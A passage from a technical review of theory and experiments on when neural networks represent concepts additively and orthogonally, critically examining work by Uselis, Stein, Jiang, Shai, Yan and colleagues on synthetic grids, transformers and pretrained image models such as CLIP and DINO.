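Next, we apply the probe for another concept *j* to both sides. The points **p** and **p**′ have the same value of *j*, so they have the same score, say 1. If a share λ of the weight in **y** falls on the neighbour with *j* flipped, which scores −1, then **y** scores 1 − 2λ. Likewise, **y**′ scores 1 − 2λ′. The equation becomes −2λ = 2λ′, and since neither share can be negative, both are zero. This holds for every other concept, so **y** = **p** and **y**′ = **p**′.

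The shortest segment therefore joins two points that differ only in concept *i*, and it is parallel to the weight vector **w**ᵢ:

**p** − **p**′ = ± (2 / ‖**w**ᵢ‖²) **w**ᵢ.

Flipping concept *i* moves the representation by the same vector from any starting point, so the representation is additive. This vector is parallel to the concept's weight vector, **w**ᵢ. Flipping concept *i* also leaves the score for concept *j* unchanged, so **w**ⱼ is orthogonal to **w**ᵢ, and the steps for the two concepts are orthogonal too.

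The paper gives this argument for the crosses. It also works for the larger training sets, because combining a single red example with all 2ᵏ⁻¹ blue ones gives a set of the right size.

### The converse, and why orthogonality needs additivity

Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse. If a representation is additive and its steps are orthogonal across concepts, a probe trained on any of the listed sets classifies every combination correctly and gives stable probabilities. The difference between any average of red points and any average of blue points is the colour step plus some mixture of the other concepts' steps. This mixture is perpendicular to the colour step, so by Pythagoras's theorem adding it can only lengthen the difference. The shortest segment between a red average and a blue average is therefore the colour step itself, which can be found from any training set containing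 two combinations that differ only in colour.

This also explains the number 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1. The combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in colour, so any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must contain both members of some pair.

If a representation is not additive, a probe can fail on a new combination of concepts even when the concept vectors are orthogonal and probes trained on every combination are perfectly accurate. Suppose a network puts the red square at (1, 1, 1), the red circle at (1, −1, −1), the blue square at (−1, 1, −1) and the blue circle at (−1, −1, 1). The centred vector for red is (1, 0, 0) and the one for square is (0, 1, 0), so every cross-concept cosine is 0. Probes trained on all four combinations can read colour from the first coordinate and shape from the second without error. But a maximum-margin colour probe trained without the blue square puts it on the red side. The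 representation is not additive (its *R*² is 0.67) because the third coordinate depends on the combination of colour and shape rather than on either concept alone.

### How many dimensions the concepts need

A further result in the 2026 paper concerns the size of the representation. For linear probes to read *k* concepts correctly in all combinations, the representation needs at least *k* dimensions:

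*d* ≥ *k*.

If each of *k* concepts has two values, each probe divides the space with one flat boundary, and the boundaries together must create at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination of values. *k* boundaries cannot create that many regions in fewer than *k* dimensions. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations. If the concepts have more values, the same argument applies to any two values of each.

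The lower bound on dimensions does not depend on how many values each concept has. A concept with 100 values can use a single coordinate, with the values at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. If *z* is that coordinate, a probe that gives value *j* the score 2*jz* − *j*² always picks the value nearest to *z*. Uselis and colleagues show that if every probe must give one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent, the representation needs at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions for *k* concepts with *n* values each. For ten concepts with ten values each, that is 91 dimensions instead of 10. When they trained representations on synthetic data, those trained with ordinary cross-entropy came closest to the lower bound of *k* dimensions. Those trained with the binary version of the loss, which the theorem assumes, typically needed about 2*k*.

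The bound holds without assuming stability or orthogonality. Orthogonality gives the same minimum number of dimensions, since a *d*-dimensional space can contain at most *d* mutually perpendicular steps. A 512-dimensional representation can thus satisfy the theorem exactly for at most 512 concepts. Fewer dimensions are available per concept as the number of concepts grows.

### How realistic is stability?

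The argument for stability is that probes can be fragile without it. Uselis and colleagues construct representations on which probes classify every combination correctly, even though the regions for some values are extremely thin and points lie almost on the boundaries. Retraining on another set can then divide the space quite differently, and adding more values does not fix this. They argue that any model that generalises robustly has to avoid such arrangements, and that if a picture shows a cat, retraining on another adequate dataset should not shift the probe towards "dog".

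That is a reasonable demand on a probe's decisions, but the theorem requires identical probabilities. In the table above, all four probes agree on every decision even though the cosine is 0.3. With a cosine of 0.1, the missing blue square would score −0.8 instead of −1, and the probability of blue would be 69% instead of 73%. Few users would notice the difference, so a system can be stable enough for practical purposes with cosines clearly above zero.

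The paper describes stability as an idealisation, expected to hold only approximately in practice. The stability requirement is also a worst-case one, since it applies to every listed training set, and the paper leaves average and approximate versions to future work. Until someone proves such a version, the theorem does not establish how small the cosines of a nearly stable system should be.

Another acknowledged limitation is that the theorem assumes a fixed encoder and considers only retraining the probes. In practice, developers train an encoder once, on one dataset, and the combinations missing from that dataset can change the encoder itself. The theorem describes the geometry an encoder must already have if probes on top of it are to meet the three requirements, but not how training would produce orthogonal concepts.

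The proof also covers only concepts with two values, and only a single vector for each combination of values. Real images of red squares differ in lighting and position, so their representations form a cloud of vectors. For concepts with more than two values, the paper tests what it calls a natural extension of the two-value condition, but it does not prove that this extension is necessary.

They present the theorem as a foundation for the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in space, and describe linear structure as a necessary consequence of compositional generalisation. This is correct under their definition of compositional generalisation, which includes stability. If the term means only that a probe classifies new combinations correctly, the example with a cosine of 0.3 shows that orthogonality is not necessary.

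### Near-orthogonality from random vectors

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) wanted to find concepts in a network without using labels. They averaged the representations of labelled images and saw that colour vectors were roughly orthogonal to shape vectors, but not to one another. They then set out to prove that this pattern holds more generally. Their extraction method relies on the pattern because, after finding one group of concepts, it removes the subspace they occupy before searching for the next.

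The theorem assumes that the vector for each combination, such as "red sphere", is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. In a space with many dimensions, the centred vectors for any colour and any shape are then very likely to be nearly orthogonal, but those for some pairs of colours and some pairs of shapes are not orthogonal.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, such random vectors have almost the same length and any two are almost perpendicular. With three colours and three shapes, the averages for red and sphere are each taken over three random vectors, and they have only "red sphere" in common. Before centring, this shared vector gives the two averages a cosine of about 1/3. Subtracting the overall average cancels its contribution almost exactly, so the cosine falls to nearly 0.

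The assumption is the argument's weak point. If the vector for "red sphere" is independent of the vector for "red cube", the two share no component that represents red, and the network has in effect memorised nine unrelated items. The cosines still vanish because of the balanced grid, the centring and the high dimension. With two colours and two shapes, four independent vectors of equal length form the tetrahedron described earlier, and a probe trained on three of the combinations gets the fourth wrong.

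The conclusion about concepts of the same kind is even less informative. In any representation, centred colour vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all be orthogonal to one another unless they are all zero.

The theorem does not assume that representations are compositional, although Stein and colleagues describe it as proof that these properties are necessary for compositionality. They add a corollary that the vector for each colour-shape combination is approximately a weighted sum of its colour and shape vectors, arguing that it correlates with those two and with no other concept vectors. These correlations do not guarantee a close approximation. On a three-by-three grid of independent vectors, the best additive fit explains only about half of the variance, and on a ten-by-ten grid about 18%.

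The theorem is more useful as a warning against treating near-zero cosines between averaged concept vectors as evidence of compositional structure. A high-dimensional representation without that structure should also produce them if its variance is spread evenly over the dimensions. Real representations often have a few dominant directions, which can make the cosines that arise by chance larger.

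### Orthogonality from predicting the next word

The remaining argument concerns language models trained to predict the next token. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts link the context to the next token. They argue that the usual training objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations of these concepts, and they extend the analysis to explain why unrelated concepts become orthogonal.

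Like the 2026 theorem, this argument depends on which of many possible solutions gradient descent selects. But Jiang and colleagues start from the process that trains the language model itself, so they do not require probes to stay the same when retrained. Their argument does, however, rely on a much simplified account of how text arises.

In simulations, the learned representations of concepts became nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on one another in the data. Orthogonality therefore does not require unrelated concepts, and a cosine near zero between two concepts in a language model is not evidence that they occur independently in its training text.

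## Experiments on networks trained with controlled data

The theorems about orthogonal concepts take the encoder as given. To find out what kind of training produces such an encoder, researchers train networks and choose which combinations of concepts the training data contain. They can change only the data and measure the cosines, probe accuracy and performance on the combinations they left out.

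### A grid with missing cells

In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues used two concepts with *n* values each, and each value appears in training with *k* values of the other concept. With ten colours, ten digits and *k* = 3, for example, each colour appears with three consecutive digits, in the staggered pattern described earlier. Training then covers 30 of the 100 combinations, with every colour and every digit equally common, and testing uses the other 70.

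The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which started from random weights. It had two linear output layers, one for each concept, on top of a shared representation. Five sets of synthetic images supplied the grids:

| Images | Concepts | Values of each |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Colored-MNIST) | Digit, colour | 10 |
| Flat hearts (dSprites) | Size, orientation | 6 |
| Rendered solids (Shapes3D) | Size, hue | 8 |
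| Irregular polygons (FunnySprites) | Shape, colour | 14 |
| Rendered animals (PUG) | Animal, background | 60 |

Uselis and colleagues made the polygons themselves and, in some runs, replaced colour with orientation. They repeated part of the work on real photographs from the MPI3D robot-arm collection.

During training, Uselis and colleagues measured accuracy on the unseen combinations after each pass through the data and kept the best-performing version of the network. A test set should not normally be used to make this choice, but they used it deliberately to give the networks every chance of success. The networks' failures are therefore convincing, though the results for their successes are somewhat optimistic.

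### More images or more combinations

In the smallest grids, each concept has three values, so with *k* = 2, training covers six of the nine combinations. The networks classified these almost perfectly, but on the three unseen combinations of colour and digit, their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percentage points to about 22%, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that each colour appears in training with only two of the three digits. A network that uses colour to predict the digit will rule out the third, which is always the right answer for the unseen combinations.

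Accuracy fell much less for other concepts, by 3 points for the orientation of the polygons and by 17 for the hue of the solids. An average over two concepts can therefore hide that one transfers well and the other hardly at all.

Uselis and colleagues then added more images of the same combinations, going from 7,500 to 30,000 images for the digits and the solids, and up to 120,000 for the hearts and the polygons. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones.

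This result is less surprising given that these runs used *k* = 1. If every red digit is a 0 and every 0 is red, a network that uses only colour gets both labels right on every training image, and more images of the same three combinations can't reveal that it ignores shape. The robot-arm photographs are a fairer test because each of the three shapes appeared in two colours, but adding images did not help there either.

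Adding combinations did help. A ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen coloured digits was 66.0% when each colour appeared with four digits and 95.1% when it appeared with eight, with 60,000 training images both times. The accuracy of a vision transformer, another type of image network, rose from 71.0% to 94.5%. The polygons were harder. Even when each value appeared with 13 of its 14 possible partners, the ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% on the remaining combinations and the transformer 66.0%. The transformer scored 57.3% in a run with twice as many images.

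The total number of images was fixed, so doubling the number of combinations also halved the number of images per combination, from 1,500 to 750. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Having fewer images per combination might discourage a network from memorising each combination, and a study of transformers described below found a similar effect.

### Three phases

From their measurements on the frozen networks, Uselis and colleagues describe three phases, which depend on the share of combinations in the training data:

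| Share of combinations | Balanced probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Concepts mixed together |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | *R*² rising, cosine falling |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | *R*² above 0.8, low cosine |

The boundaries are approximate. The paper's summary starts the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%. It also gives the final mean cosine as below 0.2, while the main text gives it as below 0.1. Cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 correspond to angles of about 78 and 84 degrees. Since the paper doesn't specify whether the concept vectors were centred first, the downward trend is more informative than either figure.

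As the share of combinations used in training grows, probe accuracy reaches its maximum long before the geometry stops changing. A network trained on 30% of the combinations and one trained on 90% would both score about 100% on a balanced probe, but the first would misclassify many of the combinations it had not been trained on, and the second far fewer. The balanced probe does not detect this difference because it is trained on every combination, while the network's output layers are not.

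The low probe scores in the first phase show that the networks had failed to encode some of the information, since even a probe trained on every combination could not recover the concepts reliably. For the coloured digits, 10% of the combinations means one digit per colour, so the network could fit the labels without distinguishing digit from colour.

*R*² and the cosine kept changing where probe accuracy did not, but Uselis and colleagues computed these two measures over the whole grid, including the trained combinations. When training covers 10% of the combinations, 90% of the grid is new to the network, compared with 10% when training covers 90%. If trained combinations fit the additive pattern better than new ones, *R*² would rise with coverage even if the network handled new combinations no better. Computing *R*² separately for the unseen combinations would show how much of the rise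 comes from the growing share of trained combinations.

In further runs, Uselis and colleagues held *k* fixed and increased *n*. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved, even though this lowers the share of combinations in training (two partners out of three is 67%, while two out of ten is 20%). The percentages are therefore not universal thresholds. The number of different values seems to matter in its own right, perhaps because 20 combinations are harder for a network to memorise than six.

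### Up to ten concepts, without an encoder

All these grids have two concepts. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with up to ten concepts, each with two to 96 values. They gave each combination of values its own randomly initialised vector and optimised these vectors directly, together with the linear probes used to read the concepts from them. The experiments used no images or encoder.

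In most settings *R*² was at least 0.7. The absolute cosine was lower between concepts than within them, and the between-concept cosine fell as the number of concepts grew. This held for two common classification losses, with or without constraining the vectors to length 1. The comparison with within-concept cosines is easy to pass when concepts have two values, because two opposite vectors always have an absolute cosine of 1.

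The figures for the larger grids are estimates, because the researchers used at most 100,000 combinations. Ten concepts with six values each give about 60 million combinations, so a run on that grid covered less than 0.2% of them.

These experiments show that a classification loss alone can produce roughly additive and orthogonal vectors. They cannot test generalisation, because without an encoder there is no way to compute a vector for a combination that was left out. Uselis and colleagues warn against reading the results as a guarantee of generalisation. In the third phase of the image experiments, a network trained on nearly every combination might likewise develop this geometry simply by fitting its training labels, so the geometry need not be the reason it succeeds on the few remaining combinations.

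### Five hidden processes in a transformer

In the image experiments, the training labels identified the concepts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network separates unlabelled concepts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token in artificial sequences.

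Five random processes generated each sequence. At every step, three of them each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. A fixed code mapped each combination of five symbols to one of 432 tokens (3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4). The transformer received only the token's number, so nothing in its input indicated that, for example, tokens 17 and 44 shared a symbol from the second process.

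To predict well, the transformer has to track what can be inferred about each process from past tokens. Three of the processes have three hidden states each, so this knowledge consists of three probabilities per process, and two numbers are enough to specify them because they add up to 1. The other two processes have a different structure but also need two numbers each. A network that tracks the five processes separately therefore needs ten dimensions, while one that tracks every joint state of all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both methods predict equally well because the processes are independent.

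Shai and colleagues first counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the final layer's output. The count was about 100 before training and 11 after. Separate tracking predicts 10 dimensions, and joint tracking predicts 135. The main network had a width of only 120, too narrow for the full joint version, but networks with 480 dimensions also settled near the smaller prediction.

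The same structure appeared in the table that assigns each token its initial vector, before any layer processes it. Distinguishing the symbols takes two dimensions for a three-symbol process and three for a four-symbol process, for a total of 12 across all the processes. After training, the table had about 12 important dimensions.

### Finding the subspaces and comparing them

The small number of dimensions does not show how the five processes share them, so Shai and colleagues used a *vary-one* analysis to find the subspace for each process. They varied the symbols of one process while holding those of the other four fixed, then subtracted the average representation, so that the remaining variation was due to that process alone. They repeated this for many settings of the other four, pooled the results and took the directions of greatest variation as the subspace.

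The method works only if one process can vary while the others stay fixed. They proposed a second method for processes that influence one another. It fits a linear regression from the representation to the known probabilities and uses the directions of the regression weights. They note that neither an accurate regression nor an accurate probe shows by itself that the subspaces are orthogonal.

One test of separation compared the total number of dimensions in the five subspaces with the number in all the vary-one data together. After training, the subspaces measured separately needed 14 dimensions in total to reach 95% of their variance, while the combined data needed 12. Before training, the separate total was far larger than the combined one, which means that the subspaces shared many directions.

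Shai and colleagues treat matching totals as a sign of orthogonality, but they show only that the subspaces share no direction. For example, two different lines in a plane have one dimension each and two together, whatever the angle between them. The 95% cut-off makes the test a little stricter. Two lines with equal variance count as a single dimension if the angle between them is below about 26 degrees, so a pair at 30 degrees would still pass.

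The evidence that the subspaces are at right angles comes from a second test, which uses the projection overlap defined earlier. For all ten pairs of processes, the overlap fell markedly during training, but only for the first two directions of each subspace. This was expected, since each process needs two dimensions. The fall from a much higher value before training shows that the network learned to separate the processes. A low final value alone would be weak evidence, because two random planes in a 120-dimensional space overlap by only about 0.02 on average.

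This can also happen when the processes are not independent. In another experiment, each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, which was designed so that tracking each process separately still lost no information. The network again needed about ten dimensions, and a linear regression recovered the probabilities for all five processes.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made tracking the five processes separately worse than tracking them together. A token that looks implausible for one process is more likely to be noise, so the network should also give it less weight for the other four, but separate tracking ignores this connection. Networks trained on noisy sequences still dropped to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, even when half the tokens were random. They stayed near ten with up to 5% noise and gradually added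 dimensions with more.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to form separate representations. The early drop to ten dimensions is consistent with this, but the number of dimensions alone cannot show that they are the same ten as in the noise-free case. The tendency was weaker in older types of network. A recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about ten to explain 95% of the variance, but one with 64 dimensions needed about 16.

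Unlike the image experiments, this one withheld no combinations, so all 432 tokens could occur in training. It shows that a network can learn unlabelled concepts and represent them in nearly orthogonal subspaces, but not how the network would represent a new combination. A token that never appeared in training would still have its random initial vector.

### When orthogonality appears during training

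Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied a different kind of separation, between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In their simplest experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of a loaded die, and the transformer had to estimate the probability of each face from the rolls so far. Two other experiments used linear regression problems and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it.

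Three *major* tasks, such as three particular dice, supplied 90% of the training sequences. Between 0 and 1,024 *minor* tasks shared the remaining 10%. Yan and colleagues computed a centred concept vector for each major task, and these three vectors span a plane. They then gave the network tasks that were not in its training data and measured how much of the resulting representations lay in this plane.

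The share was high in every run at the start of training. It stayed high in runs with few minor tasks, but in runs with many it fell until the representations of new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the plane. The network's predictions changed along with the geometry. Networks trained on few tasks treated a new die as a mixture of the dice they had memorised, while those trained on many estimated its probabilities from its rolls.

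Yan and colleagues point out that a low share is weak evidence of separation, because in their 128-dimensional networks a random vector would have less than 2% of its squared length in the plane on average. They therefore compared the directions used for new tasks with random ones. The task directions began inside the plane and moved until they overlapped with it no more than expected by chance, but the network could not predict new tasks without them, whereas it did not need the random directions.

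They tested this by suppressing parts of the representation while the network ran. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy, where 100% means the network lost all the accuracy it normally gains from reading the earlier part of the sequence.

| Experiment | Plane suppressed: major tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other subspace suppressed: major tasks | Other subspace suppressed: new tasks |
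|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions instead caused a loss of only 2–3%. Some values exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the relevant component, which reverses it rather than deleting it.

The results show that the network uses different directions for familiar and new tasks, but they don't independently test whether those directions are orthogonal. Yan and colleagues searched for the second subspace only among directions perpendicular to the plane, so it had to be orthogonal. The separation is also limited to the middle layers. In the last layers, where the representation has to contain the prediction, suppressing the second subspace harmed performance on the major tasks as well as the new ones.

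Yan and colleagues ran further experiments on Markov chains to find out why the number of tasks matters. In the original design, each additional minor task left less training data for the others, and the networks changed their method of prediction at around 150 minor tasks. When the amount of data per task was kept constant, the networks did not change their method even with 256 minor tasks. The networks had stopped memorising because there was less data for each task. The same question is open for the image experiments, where Uselis and colleagues increased the number of combinations without increasing the number of images.

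### From data to geometry to generalisation

In all these studies the researchers chose each network's training data. When two runs differ only in their data, any difference in geometry or in accuracy on unseen combinations is an effect of the data. These experiments are therefore good evidence that training on varied combinations causes both orthogonal, additive representations and better generalisation.

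These experiments provide much weaker evidence that the geometry causes the generalisation. Both improved as Uselis and colleagues added combinations to the training data, but more varied data could have improved each separately. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the angle between concepts while keeping the training data fixed, for instance by adding a penalty on the cosine, and checking whether accuracy on unseen combinations changes as well. The interventions by Yan and colleagues show that particular subspaces matter, but they do not vary the angle between them.

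Simple data may also make tidy geometry more likely. Each image in these grids shows one object with two labelled concepts, and every value is equally common. Natural images are far less regular, and some tasks require concepts to interact. In the Markov chain experiment, the right prediction depends jointly on the chain and the current symbol. The two combined almost additively in the early layers, where their interaction accounted for under 2% of the variance between combinations, but it accounted for 51% in the last layer. For the dice, where the current roll does not affect the next, the interaction never accounted for more than 1.3%. A low *R*² in a late layer may therefore reflect the task's requirements rather than a failure to learn the concepts.

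For some data, an average describes a concept poorly. Yan and colleagues hid a string of matching brackets among random symbols and used it as the task. At positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the representation. A concept vector averaged at those positions would describe hardly any individual sequence.

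These experiments differ from ordinary training most in coverage, the share of possible concept combinations that appear in the training data. In the image experiments, strongly additive and orthogonal representations appeared only when training included more than three-quarters of the combinations. For ten concepts with ten values each, that would be more than 7.5 billion combinations. Even in the noun-by-adjective grid from LAION-400M, most combinations were missing. If the share of combinations is what matters, no real dataset has nearly enough coverage. But accuracy also rose when Uselis and colleagues added values and let the share fall, so large datasets with many different values may need a much smaller share than these small grids suggest.

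## Measurements on pretrained image models

The networks in the controlled experiments learned from small sets of synthetic images. Large pretrained models learn from web-scale collections that lack most combinations of concepts, and researchers who study these models afterwards can't choose the training data. But they can test the models on images in which they control every concept, and measure how the models represent those concepts.

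### Average embeddings in CLIP

CLIP, a network released by OpenAI, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar representations. Stein and colleagues gave the image encoder pictures from CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes. Each picture showed a single sphere, cube or cylinder in red, green or blue. They averaged the representations to get vectors for the three colours, the three shapes and the nine combinations.

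After centring, the cosines between colours and shapes were near 0, while those between two colours or two shapes clearly were not. The non-zero cosines mostly result from centring, since any two of three centred vectors of equal length have a cosine of −0.5. Separate subspaces would produce the near-zero cosines, but so would nine unrelated random vectors, as the theorem in the same paper implies. The pattern also appeared for photographs of birds with three colours and three sizes, and in a language model's representations of true and false statements on three topics.

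In a second test, Stein and colleagues checked whether the vectors combine. They scored each image for each concept by taking the cosine between the image's representation and the concept vector. They then trained a linear model to predict from the scores for "red" and "sphere" whether the image showed a red sphere, and did the same for the other combinations. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every image of each combination above all other images.

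| Source of the concept vectors | CLEVR | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Stein and colleagues' own method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Principal components | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| *k*-means clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
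| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

For labelled averages on CLEVR, the paper's text gives 0.971 instead of 1.000. Both are high, but the test is easy to pass. If CLIP had memorised the nine combinations as unrelated items, a red sphere would still score high for both "red" and "sphere", because its own vector is part of both averages. A red cube would score high only for "red", so the linear model could pick out the red spheres.

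Stein and colleagues also tested reconstruction, which is more demanding, by measuring the average distance between each representation and the closest weighted sum of its concept vectors. On CLEVR, the distance was 3.16 with labelled averages and 4.93 with random vectors. A few random vectors reconstruct almost nothing in a space this large, so 4.93 is roughly the length of the representation itself. Colour and shape together therefore account for about 60% of its squared length. For the birds, the distances were 0.462 and 0.545, so the labelled concepts account for about 30%. The rest includes everything else in the picture, such as the bird's pose and the background.

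The best evidence against memorisation comes from the label-free extraction method, which finds a subspace where the images form tight clusters, then removes it before searching for the next. On CLEVR, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.992 with the labelled averages. If the model had memorised nine unrelated items, the three red ones would not have formed a group, and the method could not have found colour. If colour and shape had shared directions, removing one would have damaged the other. For the birds, the average cosine was only 0.770, so the separation in photographs is either weaker or harder to find.

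### Vectors that discriminate but do not combine

The vectors from matrix factorisation recognised single concepts well. On CLEVR, an image with a given concept scored higher than an image without it about 91% of the time on average, but the same vectors reached only 0.780 in the combination test. Stein and colleagues conclude that a vector can discriminate a concept well and still fail to compose with others.

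The toy network from the first section shows how this can happen. Take (1, 0) as the vector for red and (−1.8, 2) as the vector for square. The second vector gives these scores (dot products):

- blue square: 3.8
- red square: 0.2
- blue circle: −0.2
- red circle: −3.8

Every square outscores every circle, so the vector separates the two shapes perfectly. But it also has a large blue component, which adding the vector for red only partly cancels. The sum is (−0.8, 2), which gives the blue square 2.8 and the red square only 1.2, so a search for red squares using this sum would return blue ones.

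Rescaling the two vectors would fix this example, and the linear model in the combination test can rescale them. Matrix factorisation's low score therefore probably has another cause as well, perhaps that 91% is not perfect. The general point still holds, and it applies to probes too. A probe's weight vector only has to put each image on the right side of a boundary, so high probe accuracy does not mean that the vector represents the concept well.

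### Classifying from two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues (2025) reported neither *R*² nor the cosine for pretrained models. These models may encode much besides the two concepts under study. Such additional information distorts *R*² but affects the cosine less. If position and lighting vary in the same way for every colour and shape, their effects cancel in the averages, given enough images.

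They instead tested whether the models' concepts are additive enough to be useful. For each dataset, they used two combinations per concept value to solve the equations described earlier for the concept vectors, then classified images of all other combinations by projecting them onto these vectors. They ran the test on CLIP, on a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels, and on two networks trained with DINO, which learns from images without labels or captions.

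A perfectly additive model would classify everything correctly, and none of the models did. Accuracy depended heavily on the concept. All the models identified the background in images of rendered animals more than 90% of the time, and on every dataset the best model exceeded 90% for at least one concept. CLIP was strongest on colour, while the larger DINO network was strongest on shape, size and orientation. On photographs of a robot arm, all the models classified the object's colour almost perfectly but its shape less accurately.

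A failure in this test does not show which property is missing. If the representation is not additive, the equations give the wrong vectors. If it is additive but the concept vectors are not orthogonal, part of the shape vector counts as colour when an image is projected. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6, doubling the length of the shape step would make a blue square project onto the red side.

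Uselis and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on some combinations and tested them on the rest. The table shows the accuracy on their irregular polygons, first for a linear probe and then for a small network with two hidden layers.

| Model | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
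| Transformer, DINO | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| Transformer, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Even when trained on 93% of the combinations, the linear probes misclassified 14–24% of the new ones. The non-linear probes did better in most cases, by 12 points for the DINO ResNet-50, so some of the information was present and transferable but not encoded linearly. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a similar share of these polygons reached 80.1% accuracy, about the same as a linear probe on most of the pretrained networks. Pretraining did give an advantage when results for each model's best probe were averaged over datasets. It did not remove the need for varied combinations, since every model improved as the probes were trained on more of them.

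### A survey of nearly thirty models

The 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues measures the geometry of pretrained models directly. It covers nearly thirty networks with 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Most learned from images with captions (CLIP, OpenCLIP, two generations of MetaCLIP and two of SigLIP), and the rest are three generations of DINO, which learned from images alone.

Three datasets supply complete grids, with one image for every combination:

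| Dataset | Concepts and number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered animals (PUG-Animal) | Background 64, animal 68, size 3, texture 3 | 39,168 |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 180,000 |
| Robot-arm photographs (MPI3D) | Colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 64,800 |

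Because the grids are complete, each concept vector is an average over a balanced set of images. The vector for one colour in dSprites comes from 18,000 images.

The pretrained models had a whitened *R*² between 0.4 and 0.6. As a baseline, Uselis and colleagues used an OpenCLIP network with random weights, which scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset. The ranges overlap slightly, but every pretrained model scored above the baseline on each dataset. A sum of one vector per concept therefore captures roughly half of the whitened variation in the pretrained models, while the theorem requires it to capture all of it.

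They also examined the half that the sum does not capture, in one CLIP and one SigLIP 2 model. It was spread over many directions with none dominant, and they conclude that it has no structure. That conclusion does not follow, because the analysis rules out a single large interaction between the two concepts but not many small ones. If each animal looks slightly different against each background, the interaction can involve thousands of independent adjustments (63 × 67 = 4,221), which would also spread over every available direction.

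### The cosines in the survey

Uselis and colleagues computed the mean absolute cosine between pairs of centred vectors, both across concepts and within each concept (for example, all pairs of different colours).

| Networks | Within a concept | Between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.53–0.55 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Random weights | Higher than between concepts | 0.32 |

As in the synthetic experiments, the contrast between the two columns is less informative than it looks. Cosines within a concept depend largely on how many values the concept has. Two values always give 1, three equally distant values give 0.5, and 80 would give about 0.01. Values that lie along a line, as sizes nearly do, have cosines close to 1 however many there are. A high average within concepts is therefore unsurprising, because the datasets contain several concepts with two or three values and several that vary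 along a line.

ImageNet-AO has 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, so both concepts have many unordered values. A CLIP model had a mean cosine of 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives. The gap between within-concept and between-concept cosines nearly disappears, although the concepts are no less separate than in the other datasets. It is more useful to compare the between-concept cosine with that of an untrained network, which was 0.49 here and 0.32 in the main survey, so training clearly moves concepts towards right angles. The comparison of 0.1 with the value expected by chance is in a later section.

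The error bars that Uselis and colleagues put on the averages are standard deviations across pairs of concepts. There are only six pairs for the rendered animals, 15 for the flat shapes and 21 for the photographs. The bars show how much the pairs differ, not how much the mean would change with another sample of images or another training run. The gap between the two kinds of cosine appeared for every model and dataset. It remained when Uselis and colleagues repeated the flat-shape measurements with all 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions instead of ten of each.

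Ordered concepts typically need no more than four dimensions, and often only one or two. In OpenCLIP, for example, size and vertical position follow almost straight paths, while orientation follows a gentle curve in a plane. For the rendered animals, the number of dimensions per concept was nearly the same in CLIP, OpenCLIP and both generations of SigLIP. This suggests that the geometry does not depend on the details of one training run, although all four models learned from captioned images in much the same way.

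### Geometry and accuracy on new combinations

To relate geometry to performance, Uselis and colleagues trained one linear probe per concept on 10% of the combinations and tested the probes on combinations held out from training. On all three datasets, models with a higher *R*² had higher accuracy, and the untrained network had the lowest *R*² and accuracy. The relationship held when they trained the probes on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

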